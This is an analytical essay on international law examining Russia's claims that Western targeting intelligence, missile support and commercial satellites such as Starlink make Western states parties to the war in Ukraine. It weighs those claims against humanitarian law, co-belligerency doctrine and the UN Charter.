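# Russia's claims that Western targeting data and commercial satellites make the West a party to the war in Ukraine

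## What it means to be a party to a war

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and backed separatists in the eastern Donbas region. On 24 February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country, sending in troops from its own territory, from Crimea and from Belarus. Dozens of states, most of them members of NATO or the European Union, have helped Ukraine resist. They supply weapons and ammunition and train Ukrainian soldiers; the EU, as Hofer (2023) notes, had never before paid for lethal equipment for a country outside the union. The United States and others share intelligence, some of it about where Russian forces are. Private companies provide satellite images, and Ukrainian units rely heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. (SpaceX sells a separate version, Starshield, to governments and armed forces.)

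Western governments have maintained that this help does not make them parties to the war, but Russian officials say that some of it does. In May 2022 Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, said that Washington was in effect coordinating Ukrainian operations and so "directly participating in military actions" against Russia, an accusation that Wentker discusses in *At war?* (2023). Such statements tend to conflate three claims. A different treaty governs each, and one can be true while another is false.

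| Claim | Governing rule | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian forces may attack a particular object | Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions | What the object contributes to military action, and what its loss would gain the attacker |
| A Western state is a party to the war | Common Article 2 of the Geneva Conventions, and state practice | What that state itself does |
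| Russia may use force on that state's territory | Article 51 of the UN Charter | Whether that state has taken part in an armed attack on Russia |

### When an object is a lawful target

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, whichever side started it. It allows attacks only on military objectives. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, an object qualifies only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

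Ownership and nationality don't matter for either condition. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a commercial antenna can qualify by its use, for example if an artillery unit is sending orders through it. The antenna stops qualifying if the unit leaves and a school takes it over. Even when a target is lawful, an attacker has to consider the harm to civilians nearby, which must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage expected, as the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) explains in its casebook. Commercial satellites, which a Russian diplomat described as possible targets in 2022, have both civilian and military users.

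Article 52(2) does not authorize the use of force against another country. Even if a depot in Poland held shells bound for Ukraine and met both conditions, a Russian missile strike on it would be a use of force against Poland, and Russia would have to justify it under the UN Charter.

### When a state becomes a party

A party to an armed conflict is a state or organised armed group that is itself fighting in the legal sense, so the other side may lawfully attack its forces under humanitarian law. A co-belligerent is a state that has become a party to an existing conflict alongside another state. Some recent writers prefer the synonym "co-party".

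Common Article 2, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, applies the conventions to declared wars and to any other armed conflict between states, even if one of them denies that a state of war exists. The drafters deliberately left "armed conflict" undefined. According to the ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), they wanted the law to depend on the facts and not on the labels that governments choose. Russia's name for the invasion, a "special military operation", therefore doesn't affect whether the conventions apply. Lawyers now generally define an armed conflict between states as a resort to armed force between them, a definition that the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave in 1995. Even a minor skirmish between two armies can be enough, but selling or giving military equipment to one side is not, in the ICRC's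 view.

That settles how a war between two states begins. It is less help when a war is already going on and another state assists one side, and no treaty contains a test for that. Alexander Wentker, of the Max Planck Institute in Heidelberg, has done much of the work on this gap; his book *Party Status to Armed Conflict in International Law* (2024) starts from the observation that lawyers have concentrated on whether a conflict exists and paid less attention to who is in it. Wentker, Jackson and Hill-Cawthorne (2024), in *Identifying co-parties to armed conflict in international law*, propose two conditions, both of which a state has to meet:

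- Its acts have a direct connection to the hostilities, meaning to the acts that harm the enemy.
- It cooperates or coordinates with another party on those hostilities. Two states that fight the same enemy separately are in two separate wars.

Wentker's rough test for the first condition is whether the act harms the adversary in one step or is an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. For the second condition, he looks at whether the state helps decide how the operations are run.

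Giving money does not meet this test. Neither does delivering shells, however many, or providing general combat training, because the harm comes only when somebody fires the shells or uses the training. Flying another country's troops to the front line could meet it, as could refuelling its combat aircraft on a particular mission or helping to plan a particular attack. Sharing intelligence may or may not meet it, depending on how closely the intelligence is tied to a specific strike. The state need not want to be a party, or believe that it is one, but it must know the relevant facts, so a government that another state has deceived about the use of its help would not meet the conditions. Wentker and colleagues are explicit that a state's status depends on its own acts, so an accusation from the enemy does not make it a party.

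State practice gives this view some support. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States regarded Kuwait and Qatar as its co-belligerents because they let it launch attacks from their territory, although neither used force itself. It did not regard Ireland, Italy or Germany as co-belligerents, since they had only allowed stopovers. Kuwait disputed the facts but, Wentker observes, did not dispute the legal consequence that would follow from them. On the same reasoning, Belarus could be a party to the present war on Russia's side, depending on how far it coordinated with the Russian army and what it knew.

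Alexander Orakhelashvili, a professor at the University of Birmingham, rejects the whole approach. In *Legal arguments and political cost*, he argues that a state is a party only when its own organs or armed forces are in an actual military confrontation with those of another state. He sees no middle ground between fighting and not fighting. He considers phrases such as "some degree" of coordination too elastic to be a legal test, and thinks they risk treating accomplices as belligerents. On his account, Kuwait and Qatar might have been co-aggressors in the 2003 Iraq war without being parties to it.

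He has a point about the elasticity, and there is little practice to go on. It comes from a handful of governments, usually with something at stake, and from criminal judgments about conflicts involving armed groups. Still, it fits Wentker's account better than his. The Netherlands, for instance, considered that Kuwait was not a party to the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s because it was not *directly* involved, which would be an odd reason to give if the only issue were whether Kuwaiti forces were shooting. The disagreement makes no difference for much of the help to Ukraine, since supplying arms or ordinary training does not make a state a party on either view. North Korea, which sent troops to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region, looks like a party on both.

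### Breaking neutrality and assisting another state

Neutrality is the legal position of a state outside a conflict. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907 and related customary law, a neutral state must refrain from certain kinds of military assistance and stop the warring parties from using its territory. Arming one side is hard to reconcile with those duties as they stood in 1907. Lawyers disagree about how far the duties still apply under the UN Charter, particularly when the assistance goes to a victim of aggression.

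Even if Western states have broken their duties as neutrals, that does not necessarily make them parties to the war. Wentker finds it strange to say that breaking such a duty ends a state's neutrality, since the duties bind only neutral states. Traditional law also gave belligerents specific measures against a neutral that broke its duties, which would have made little sense if the neutral had already become an enemy. The law of neutrality was meant to keep wars from spreading, and a rule that made a state a belligerent for any serious breach would spread them.

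The best test is the Iran–Iraq war, during which Kuwait reportedly opened its airspace to Iraqi combat aircraft and gave Iraq money and logistical support. Iran called Kuwait a party to the war, but other states did not. Even Iran, according to Wentker and colleagues, seems to have based its claim on the extent of Kuwait's involvement, not on the breach of neutrality itself. Some scholars have argued that a state loses its neutral status if it violates neutrality systematically or significantly, and American officials and courts have drawn on that idea. But they used it to decide which armed groups, besides al-Qaeda, the United States could fight under its own domestic law, which is a very different situation from a war between states.

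A state can be legally responsible for assisting another state without being a party to its war. Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a set of rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, covers a state that knowingly helps another to commit an internationally wrongful act. Ukraine's defence of its territory is not a wrongful act, so help with it does not fall under Article 16. If Ukraine used a donated missile for an unlawful attack on civilians, and the donor had known that it would, the donor could be responsible for its help and might owe reparation. Orakhelashvili and the writers he criticises agree that this responsibility would not make the donor a party to the war.

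### Self-defence and who started the war

The UN Charter prohibits force between states, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Only grave uses of force count as armed attacks. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support was not an armed attack, though it could be unlawful in other ways. The case concerned rebels, not a government under invasion, but the ruling makes it difficult to describe arms deliveries alone as an armed attack on Russia.

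Under the right of collective self-defence, Ukraine may ask other states for help and they may give it, including by sending their own forces to fight, so long as the force is necessary and proportionate. A state that helps lawfully can still be a party to the war. If a French squadron bombed Russian positions at Ukraine's request, France could be acting lawfully under the UN Charter, but it would become a party as soon as the bombing began.

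Humanitarian law protects people caught up in wars regardless of who began them. If only aggressors counted as parties, the rules on sparing civilians and treating prisoners would bind only one side. The ICRC therefore treats the lawfulness of the resort to force as irrelevant to whether humanitarian law applies. For the same reason, a Western government cannot rebut the charge that it is a party to the war by saying that Ukraine has a right to defend itself.

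Proof that a Western state had become a party would not entitle Russia to strike that state, because there is no right of self-defence against lawful self-defence. It would, however, make members of that state's armed forces lawful targets under humanitarian law, even though a strike on them would still violate the Charter. Some lawyers disagree, holding that once two states are at war with each other, humanitarian law alone governs the force between them, which would make party status matter much more. Wentker replies that the Charter's prohibition applies to individual acts of force and makes no exception for states already at war. That seems right, because otherwise an aggressor could escape the prohibition by starting a war.

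When Putin announced the invasion, he invoked the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and cited requests for help from two separatist "republics" in Donetsk and Luhansk that Russia had recognised three days earlier. If that justification were sound, Ukraine would be using force unlawfully, and Russia could defend itself against states that joined in on Ukraine's side. The UN General Assembly took the opposite view on 2 March 2022, when it voted 141 to 5 to deplore Russia's aggression. Even if Western states have done what Russia alleges, Russia would have a right to strike their territory only if its account of February 2022 were correct, or if it had suffered a separate armed attack that was not itself lawful defence of Ukraine.

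### Companies and their employees

SpaceX cannot be a party to this war. In principle, only states can be parties to a conflict between states, with exceptions for international organisations and certain national liberation movements. Wentker and colleagues allow that some corporations might be parties to a civil war if they were organised enough to fight one. The acts of private persons also do not start a war between states unless they act on a state's behalf. If a government directed a company's part in a particular operation, the company's conduct could count as the government's own, and the question would then be whether the government was a party.

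None of this protects the company's equipment, since Article 52(2) applies to a privately owned terminal just as it does to an army radio. The company's employees, however, are civilians, and Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three requirements for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause harm of a certain gravity, the causal link to that harm must be direct, and the act must be designed to cause it in support of one party and to the detriment of another. The last requirement concerns the objective purpose of the act, not the person's state of mind.

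A contractor who steers a drone onto a Russian vehicle is taking a direct part in hostilities, while an engineer in California who keeps a satellite network running for all its customers is not. A technician who adjusts coverage for one planned attack is a harder case. An employee who works inside a military objective without taking a direct part in hostilities remains a civilian, and the attacker must count that person when weighing incidental harm, but the employee's presence does not make the building immune from attack.

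Direct participation is a test for individuals. An employee who meets it can temporarily lose protection from attack without the employee's country becoming a party to the war. Volodin's phrase about the United States "directly participating" resembles the name of this test, and the ideas do overlap, since Wentker borrows its requirement of direct causation for his own test of when states become parties.

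### Who speaks for Russia

The president has the most authority because, under the Russian constitution, he directs foreign policy and commands the armed forces. When Putin describes what Russia would regard as participation in the war, he is stating the government's official position, and he would also give any order that followed from it.

The Foreign Ministry carries out the policy the president sets. International law presumes that a foreign minister, like a head of state or head of government, can speak for the state and commit it. The ministry's spokespeople and its diplomats at the United Nations have no such general presumption, but they speak officially, and their statements are good evidence of Russia's legal position.

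Dmitry Medvedev's statements are weaker evidence of Russia's legal position than statements from Putin or the Foreign Ministry, unless Putin or the ministry adopts the same position. Medvedev was president from 2008 to 2012 and then prime minister until January 2020, when he became deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, a body that advises the president and is chaired by him. The post gives Medvedev access to the leadership but no command over the armed forces and no general power to commit Russia by his words. He often publishes his most threatening remarks on his own social media accounts, and they may well be signals that the Kremlin wants foreign governments to hear.

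## The 2022 warning that commercial satellites may be attacked

### What Russian diplomats said

On 26 October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy director of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, spoke in a debate on outer space in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. EarthSky's *Russia threatens attacks on civilian satellites* (2022) quotes the English text that Russia's UN mission posted online. Vorontsov complained that the United States and its allies were using civilian space infrastructure, some of it commercial, for military purposes. He said these states apparently did not realise that "such actions in fact constitute indirect participation in military conflicts". He added, "Quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation."

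Vorontsov's statement was more cautious than most of the headlines it produced. He called the participation "indirect", said satellites "may" be targets, and named no company, though Starlink was the obvious example. The Russian state news agency TASS ran the story under the headline *US satellites may be legitimate targets if used in conflict in Ukraine* and left the sentence about indirect participation out of its quotation.

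He had said nearly the same thing six weeks earlier in Geneva, at a UN working group on reducing threats in space, as Tingley reported in *Russia says private satellites could become 'legitimate target' during wartime* (2022). On 4 October, Vorontsov read the First Committee a statement by his superior, Vladimir Yermakov. TASS's *US uses space infrastructure for military purposes in Ukrainian context* quotes the same passage from that statement, but the verbatim record of the session, the United Nations' *First Committee 3rd meeting* (2022), does not contain it. The chair had asked delegates to keep to eight minutes and post longer texts online, so TASS was probably quoting the written version.

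Yermakov and Vorontsov both repeated the warning at the next year's General Assembly session. Yermakov did so in an interview with Russian media, which TASS published as *Quasi-civilian space facilities likely targets for retaliatory strike*. Three days later, in *Statement by Konstantin Vorontsov, Deputy Head of the Delegation*, Vorontsov (2023) introduced the sentence about targets with "We repeat for those who refuse to understand". A year later, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) kept only the first half of the warning.

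| Date | Speaker and setting | On the Western role | On satellites as targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2022 | Vorontsov, working group in Geneva | "indirect involvement in military conflicts" | "may become a legitimate target for retaliation" |
| 4 October 2022 | Yermakov, written statement | "indirect participation in armed conflicts" | "can become a legitimate target for retaliation" |
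| 26 October 2022 | Vorontsov, First Committee | "indirect participation in military conflicts" | "may become a legitimate target for retaliation" |
| 16 October 2023 | Yermakov, interview | "indirect participation in armed conflicts" | Could "quite logically" become one |
| 19 October 2023 | Vorontsov, First Committee | "indirect involvement in armed conflicts" | "may become a legitimate target for retaliation" |
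| 29 October 2024 | Russian representative, First Committee | "indirect participation in armed conflicts" | Nothing |

The 2024 omission should not be read as a retraction, since no Russian official presented it as one. But in the same speech, Russia proposed that states promise not to destroy, damage or disrupt each other's space objects. That promise would bar Russia from shooting down a Starlink satellite, or even jamming one. States would also have to promise not to use space objects to destroy targets on Earth, and not to help private companies do so. Moscow could argue that the second promise covers a satellite network that guides drones.

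Vorontsov also relied on the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which he said provides for the "exclusively peaceful" use of space. This is wrong, or at least much too broad. Article IV reserves only the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful purposes. In orbit around the Earth, it prohibits only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Russia, like the United States, has operated military communications and reconnaissance satellites for decades. The Russian delegation also told the third session of the Geneva working group that all satellites in orbit can by their nature serve both peaceful and military purposes.

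The United States replied the next day. John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, promised "an appropriate response in an appropriate way" to any attack on US infrastructure, according to ABS-CBN News' *Russia to be accountable if satellites attacked*. A reporter then asked what that would look like and whether NATO would join in. Jean-Pierre declined to speculate, saying only that the response would come "in a time and manner of our choosing", according to the White House transcript, *Press Gaggle by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre En Route Syracuse, NY* (2022). Neither disputed that a commercial satellite could be a lawful target, or said whether the United States would regard such a strike as an armed attack.

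### Whether a satellite can be a military objective

"Quasi-civilian" is not a legal category. Under Additional Protocol I, every object is either a military objective or a civilian object, including a satellite with both military and civilian users.

The first condition in Article 52(2) is that the target makes an effective contribution to military action. Gadkari (2023), in *Reflecting on Russia's Statement Considering Commercial Satellites as Military Targets*, argues that Starlink is civilian in its nature, location and purpose but that Ukraine's use of it is military. Gadkari was a law student at the time, but the point is standard. A satellite that relays video from a Ukrainian drone unit meets the condition even if it is also carrying phone calls from a hospital. The hospital's calls matter later, when the attacker weighs the harm to civilians.

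The second condition, a definite military advantage, is harder to meet than Gadkari allows. Cutting off Ukrainian troops from the whole network would be an advantage, but destroying one satellite might achieve almost nothing. A Starlink satellite orbits the Earth in about an hour and a half and is in view of any particular trench for only a few minutes, after which the terminal switches to another. Starlink had around 3,000 satellites when Gadkari wrote and has many more now. Russia would have to disable many of them to have a military effect, and each spends most of its time over other countries.

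Maxar, an American satellite imaging company whose pictures have helped Ukrainian forces follow events almost in real time, has a much smaller fleet. Losing one satellite could delay new pictures of a sector by hours or days, which could give Russia a clear advantage if an offensive were under way there.

If the satellite meets both conditions, the attacker must then weigh the expected civilian harm. For a satellite network, much of that harm would fall outside Ukraine, but it still counts because the rule protects civilians of any nationality. The harm that counts is death, injury and damage to civilian objects. Inconvenience, such as a village losing its internet connection for a week, does not. But if an ambulance service loses its only link, people may die, and an attacker who could foresee those deaths must count them.

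### Debris, and the choice between jamming and destruction

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites, the defunct Soviet-era Cosmos 1408, with a missile. This created more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and hundreds of thousands of smaller ones. EarthSky notes that in the week of Vorontsov's speech, controllers had to move the International Space Station to avoid a fragment. Any of those pieces can destroy another satellite, whose fragments can destroy more. At some density of objects, the collisions might sustain themselves, which is called the Kessler syndrome.

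Gadkari concludes that a missile strike that adds debris to crowded orbits violates humanitarian law, even if the satellite is a military objective. Articles 35(3) and 55 of Additional Protocol I prohibit methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The prohibition in Article 35(3) is absolute, so no military advantage can outweigh the damage.

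That argument goes too far for a single strike. The damage must be widespread, long-term and severe all at once, and the protocol's drafters understood "long-term" to mean decades. Starlink satellites fly low enough for the thin upper atmosphere to drag most fragments down within a few years, although an explosion throws some into higher orbits. An empty orbit also may not count as part of the "natural environment" at all. The argument is much stronger against a campaign to destroy hundreds of satellites, and only a campaign of that size would seriously damage Starlink. But it would also endanger everybody's satellites, including Russia's.

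Jamming avoids most of this. A jammer near the front drowns out the signal for terminals within its range while the satellite keeps serving everyone else, and it creates no debris. Many lawyers would not call it an attack, since the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence. Article 57 requires an attacker to take all feasible precautions, in its choice of means and methods, to minimise harm to civilians. If Russia could cut off a drone unit's connection by jamming or shelling its terminals, destroying the satellite instead would be very hard to justify.

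Calling an attack "retaliation" does not widen what Russia may lawfully do. In the law of armed conflict, a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act by which one side tries to make the other stop breaking the rules. Article 52(1) forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so the doctrine cannot justify an attack on a civilian satellite, and Russia would not need it to attack a satellite that is a military objective. Vorontsov may not have had the doctrine in mind. *Russia warns West we can target your commercial satellites* (2022), a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, translates the phrase as "a retaliatory strike", which is ordinary military language.

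### What a strike would mean for the satellite's home state

None of the steps above depends on whether the United States is a party to the war, and the result would be the same for a Brazilian satellite. Russia therefore cannot conclude that a state is fighting it just because that state's satellite is a lawful target.

Vorontsov did not quite draw that inference. "Indirect participation" has no settled legal meaning, and if it describes the Western role, it does not help Moscow, because it meets neither Wentker's test, which requires a *direct* connection to the hostilities, nor Orakhelashvili's stricter one.

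A better argument for Russia starts from Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states internationally responsible for what their companies do in space. Some lawyers read this as making a company's acts in space acts of its state. Even then, the state would be a party to the war only if those acts amounted to taking part in it, and selling internet access to an army that chooses its own targets looks more like delivering shells than helping to plan an attack.

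Attacking a commercial satellite could also violate the UN Charter. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it. A US-registered satellite isn't American territory, but if Russia deliberately destroyed one, it would very probably be using force against the United States and would have to justify it under the Charter.

Russia could point to naval warfare for a precedent. The San Remo Manual, a restatement of the law of war at sea that experts completed in 1994, accepts that a belligerent may attack a neutral merchant ship that assists the enemy's intelligence system. The ship's flag state does not become a party to the war. The analogy is fair and helps explain how a satellite could be a target while its state remained at peace. But the manual deals with how belligerents fight and assumes that they are otherwise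 entitled to use force, so Russia would still have to rely on its February 2022 claim of self-defence.

Whether the United States could respond with force is less clear. Only an armed attack triggers the right of self-defence under Article 51, and Gadkari thinks the loss of a private satellite would be hard to classify as one. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice did not rule out that the mining of a single warship might be enough. An uncrewed commercial satellite is a weaker case than a warship, but the destruction of a large part of a network on which the American armed forces also depend would be a stronger one. The White House's vague reply left all of these possibilities open.

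### Starlink and Starshield in 2026

The Russian warning remained hypothetical for four years. It came up again in autumn 2026, during an argument about how far Ukrainian drones should be able to fly using an American network.

Starlink does not work over Russia, and Ukraine had long wanted to change that. The *Financial Times* reported in August that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, had agreed to a Ukrainian request to use it for strikes there but considered the matter a political decision for the White House. In September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, urged Musk to extend the coverage so that Ukraine could hit missile launchers inside Russia. A few days later the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told a Russian television journalist that providing Starlink data for deep strikes would be "a very damaging, potentially dangerous, and reckless step", according to Meduza's *Kremlin says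 enabling Starlink-equipped Ukrainian drones to strike deep inside Russia* (2026). Peskov gave a warning in that statement but made no legal claim, and he did not call the satellites targets or the United States a party to the war.

In mid-October, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their connections when they flew faster than 160 kilometres per hour. Commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions. The speed limit also hampered air defence during daily Russian raids. Officials said the limits ended on Saturday 24 October, according to *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

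On the same Saturday, Musk accused the Ukrainian military of breaking the civilian Starlink network's terms of service by using it for "offensive drone strikes to kill people". He said SpaceX had closed that loophole the week before. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelenskyy on defence technology, replied that Ukraine "physically" could not use civilian Starlink for deep or medium-range strikes, because it already cut drones off at 70 to 90 kilometres per hour inside Ukraine and did not work in Russia at all. If those figures are right, they are a good answer about long-range drones, but they don't rule out attacks by slower drones on Russian positions near the front, which are also offensive in the ordinary sense of the word.

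Musk gave a further reason a few days later, in reply to a post about Russia's ability to blow up satellites. He wrote that Starlink could serve military infrastructure, but not "unequivocally offensive strikes that make it fair game to be struck back". He added that an enemy who blew up Starlink satellites would start "a domino effect of destruction" and leave so much debris that space became unusable. Russian media translated "fair game" as "lawful target", which makes a businessman's colloquial remark sound like a legal concession.

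Musk's distinction doesn't work as law, because Article 52(2) refers to military action, and defending a trench is as much military action as bombing an airfield. A network that connects Ukrainian headquarters is already making an effective contribution, whether or not it also steers drones. Restrictions could still make a small difference, because Russia gains less by attacking a network that does less for the Ukrainian army. The distinction is more plausible as a prediction of what might provoke Moscow, since Peskov's warning was about deep strikes.

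Meduza's *Elon Musk argues that the threat of Russian anti-satellite attacks* (2026) interprets Musk's post as suggesting that fear of Russian attack led to the October limits. That may be right, in which case the threat worked without an attack. But Musk was explaining why Starlink must remain a civilian operation, and the 160-kilometre limit applied to Starshield. He maintained that the US government controlled whatever had changed at Starshield. Donald Trump said that he had not made the decision, while Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk. Western media reported that the initiative was Musk's own.

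This dispute has some bearing on whether the United States is a party to the war. If SpaceX set the limits by itself, they were a company's business decision, but if the White House set them, the US government was deciding what Ukrainian drones could do in battle. That would be a little closer to the influence over operations that Wentker looks for, but still not very close, because the speed limit applied to every drone rather than to a particular attack, and it made Ukraine's attacks harder. The case for calling the United States a party would be much stronger if Washington had switched on coverage over a Russian missile base for a strike it had discussed with Kyiv.

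The Russian Foreign Ministry made a different complaint about Starlink in October 2026, arguing that it is used to interfere in other states. That accusation concerns sovereignty, and even if well founded, it would not make a satellite a military objective. The ministry's 2023 and 2024 speeches at the First Committee had named no company. They concern infrastructure in space, and their warning does not extend to firms that analyse data on the ground, such as Palantir, the American company whose software Ukraine's armed forces use.

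## Putin's 2024 warning on long-range missiles and NATO data

### What Putin said

Vorontsov had called the Western role in the war "indirect". On 12 September 2024 Putin described a decision that, in his view, would make it direct. American and British officials were discussing whether Ukraine could fire Western missiles deep into Russia. Washington still let Ukraine use American weapons only in occupied territory and against some targets in Russian border regions, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Warns West Risks ‘War’ if It Backs Ukraine Long-Range Strikes* (2024). A state television reporter asked Putin about the discussions. *Putin verbatim* reproduces the Kremlin's English text of his answer, which goes as follows:

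1. Ukraine already hits Russia with drones, but Western precision missiles are "a completely different story".
2. The missiles are useless without satellite intelligence, which Ukraine lacks and can get only from NATO or EU countries.
3. Only NATO military personnel can enter the flight assignments, meaning the route and target instructions that go into a missile before launch. Putin thought this might be "the key point".
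4. To permit the strikes is therefore to decide that NATO countries will be directly involved in the conflict.
5. If they are, Russia will make "appropriate decisions" in response to the threats it faces.

Some accounts report that Putin said NATO countries would be "at war with Russia", others that they would be "parties to the war in Ukraine". Both phrases appear in the Kremlin's English text, two sentences apart, so they are not rival translations.

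Putin's Russian wording is less legal than the English phrase "parties to the war" suggests. He spoke of the "direct participation" (*pryamoye uchastiye*) of NATO countries in the war in Ukraine. The Kremlin's translator supplied the word "parties" (Putin did not use the Russian word for a party, *storona*), so the phrase does not show that he chose a legal term carefully. Where the English has "at war", he said that these countries *voyuyut s Rossiyey*, literally "are fighting Russia". Amu TV's *Putin says West will be fighting directly with Russia* is closer to the original. The practical difference is small, since a state that is fighting Russia is a party to a conflict with it.

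Moscow had issued similar warnings before. In September 2022 it said the United States would become a "party to the conflict" if it gave Ukraine longer-range missiles, according to a timeline in The Moscow Times (2024). Washington delivered the first of these missiles a year later, and Russia did not treat the United States as an enemy state. In June 2024 Putin said Western help with attacks on Russian territory would mark "direct involvement in the war". He threatened to arm others against Western targets in return, as OPB's *Putin warns that Russia could provide long-range weapons to others* (2024) reported.

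### How the missiles find their targets

The missiles work differently, though Putin treated them all alike. ATACMS is an American ballistic missile that Ukraine fires from a truck-mounted launcher. It steers by satellite navigation and its own motion sensors, so the crew mainly needs the target's coordinates, which they enter into the launcher's computer. Ukrainian crews have used the same launchers to fire shorter-range rockets since 2022. Putin's claim that only NATO soldiers can enter the flight assignment is therefore hard to believe for ATACMS.

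The claim is more plausible for Storm Shadow and SCALP, the British and French versions of one cruise missile, which Ukrainian bombers launch. The missile flies low and checks its position against a stored terrain map. Near the end, it compares the image from its infrared camera with a stored picture of the target. Before take-off, somebody has to plan a route around Russian air defences, assemble the terrain data and prepare that picture. This takes skill and a lot of data, but the skill can be taught, and Putin offered no evidence that Ukrainians had not learned it.

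Putin's claim about the data was better supported. Storm Shadow relies on American navigation equipment, which gave Washington a veto over its use, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, Sept. 6-13, 2024* (2024). *Ukraine Says It Struck a Chemical Plant Inside Russia*, a 2025 report on the Antiwar website, adds that Ukraine needs American targeting data to fire it. Targeting data is information precise and timely enough to direct a weapon at a particular target. Ukraine has some other sources. In 2022 a Ukrainian charity bought the use of a radar satellite from ICEYE, a Finnish company, and Ukraine also buys commercial images. Any public map shows an airfield's runway, but it is much harder to know which aircraft are parked there on a given morning and where the air defences have moved.

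Simon Saradzhyan, in Russia Matters' *Does Western Help With Missile Targeting Cross Putin's Red Line in War* (2024), pointed out that Ukraine had been firing Storm Shadows at occupied territory, including Crimea, since 2023, and had reportedly used Western satellite data since early 2022. If Putin was right that Ukrainians couldn't program the missiles, Western specialists had been doing it for more than a year, and Russia had not responded as if it were at war with NATO. Moscow can't easily say that Crimea was different, because it claims Crimea as Russian territory. Saradzhyan concluded that Putin was worried about the damage the missiles could do in Russia, not about who entered the data.

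He also noted that the most advanced versions of Storm Shadow reportedly fly 555 kilometres, far enough to reach Moscow from northern Ukraine. *Ukraine gets green light to attack Russian territory* (2024), from the Polish research institute OSW, puts the range of the versions Ukraine received at about 250 kilometres and that of the longest-range ATACMS at 300. OSW objects to the term "deep strikes" for weapons of this kind.

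### British involvement and the leaked German call

The best evidence for Putin's claim about NATO personnel came from Germany. In February 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz explained why he would not give Ukraine the Taurus, a German cruise missile with a longer range. He said that German soldiers must not be linked to the targets it hit, and that Germany could not do what Britain and France were doing for "target control". The British Ministry of Defence replied that Ukraine's armed forces were responsible for the use and targeting of Storm Shadow. Britain had acknowledged only that it had a small number of personnel in Ukraine, and had not linked them to the missile.

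A few days later the head of the Russian broadcaster RT published a recording of German air force officers discussing Taurus on an insecure line. The German government confirmed the interception. One officer said that the British supported Storm Shadow missions remotely and had a few people in Ukraine, while the French did not. The officers discussed whether Germans should plan Taurus missions, perhaps passing the data through the manufacturer, or spend months training Ukrainians to do it.

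The call is good evidence that British personnel helped with Storm Shadow missions, though the officer was describing another country's arrangements. It is also evidence against Putin's stronger claim, since the officers thought Ukrainians could learn the work. Sending the data through a manufacturer would still have involved Germany if the government was directing what the company sent.

### What the United States has supplied

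The United States was helping Ukraine with targeting well before the argument about missiles. In May 2022 newspapers reported that US intelligence had helped Ukraine kill Russian generals and sink the cruiser *Moskva*. Officials told NBC they had identified the ship and confirmed its position when Ukraine asked, but had not known Ukraine would attack it. The Pentagon spokesman, John Kirby, said the United States did not "participate in targeting decisions". Wentker describes a portal where the United States and other NATO states reportedly uploaded intelligence that Ukraine could read in real time.

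In March 2025 Adam Entous of the *New York Times* published a much fuller account, based on interviews with officials in several countries. At an American base in Wiesbaden, Germany, US and Ukrainian officers met each morning to pick the most valuable Russian targets. Intelligence officers then located them and sent the coordinates to Ukraine. The Americans called these locations "points of interest" so that they could truthfully deny passing on "targets". The Americans could also disable Ukraine's HIMARS rocket launchers by deactivating an electronic key card. A European intelligence chief told Entous he was surprised by how deeply the Americans were involved, saying "They are part of the kill chain now." Points on Russian soil were off limits at first, but Washington relaxed that rule during 2024.

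Kirby's denial is difficult to reconcile with those morning meetings, although he gave it in May 2022, when the arrangement was only beginning.

In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. In *US cuts off intelligence sharing with Ukraine*, GZERO Media expected this to affect the battlefield sooner than the halt in weapons deliveries. The cooperation later expanded. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that US intelligence had for months been advising Ukraine on the routes, altitude and timing of drone attacks on Russian oil refineries. Some of its sources said Ukraine chose the targets and the Americans described their weak points, but another said Washington also set priorities.

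Those drones were made in Ukraine, and in September 2024 Putin had treated Ukrainian-made weapons as a separate matter. But planning a drone's route past Russian radar is closer to taking part in an attack than giving Ukraine a missile to aim itself.

### When sharing intelligence makes a state a party

In May 2022, more than two years before Putin's warning, Michael Schmitt, who taught at the US Military Academy at West Point, rejected the British jurist Christopher Greenwood's view that intelligence support can never make a state a party to a conflict. Writing in Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium*, Schmitt argued that it depends on whether the state intends to contribute to a specific operation, how much the operation benefits, how integral the help is to the operation, and how soon the recipient uses that help. Precisely locating a target for Ukrainian forces would be enough, but a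 general account of Russian deployments would not. If the press reports were accurate, he wrote, the supporting states "arguably have become parties to the conflict".

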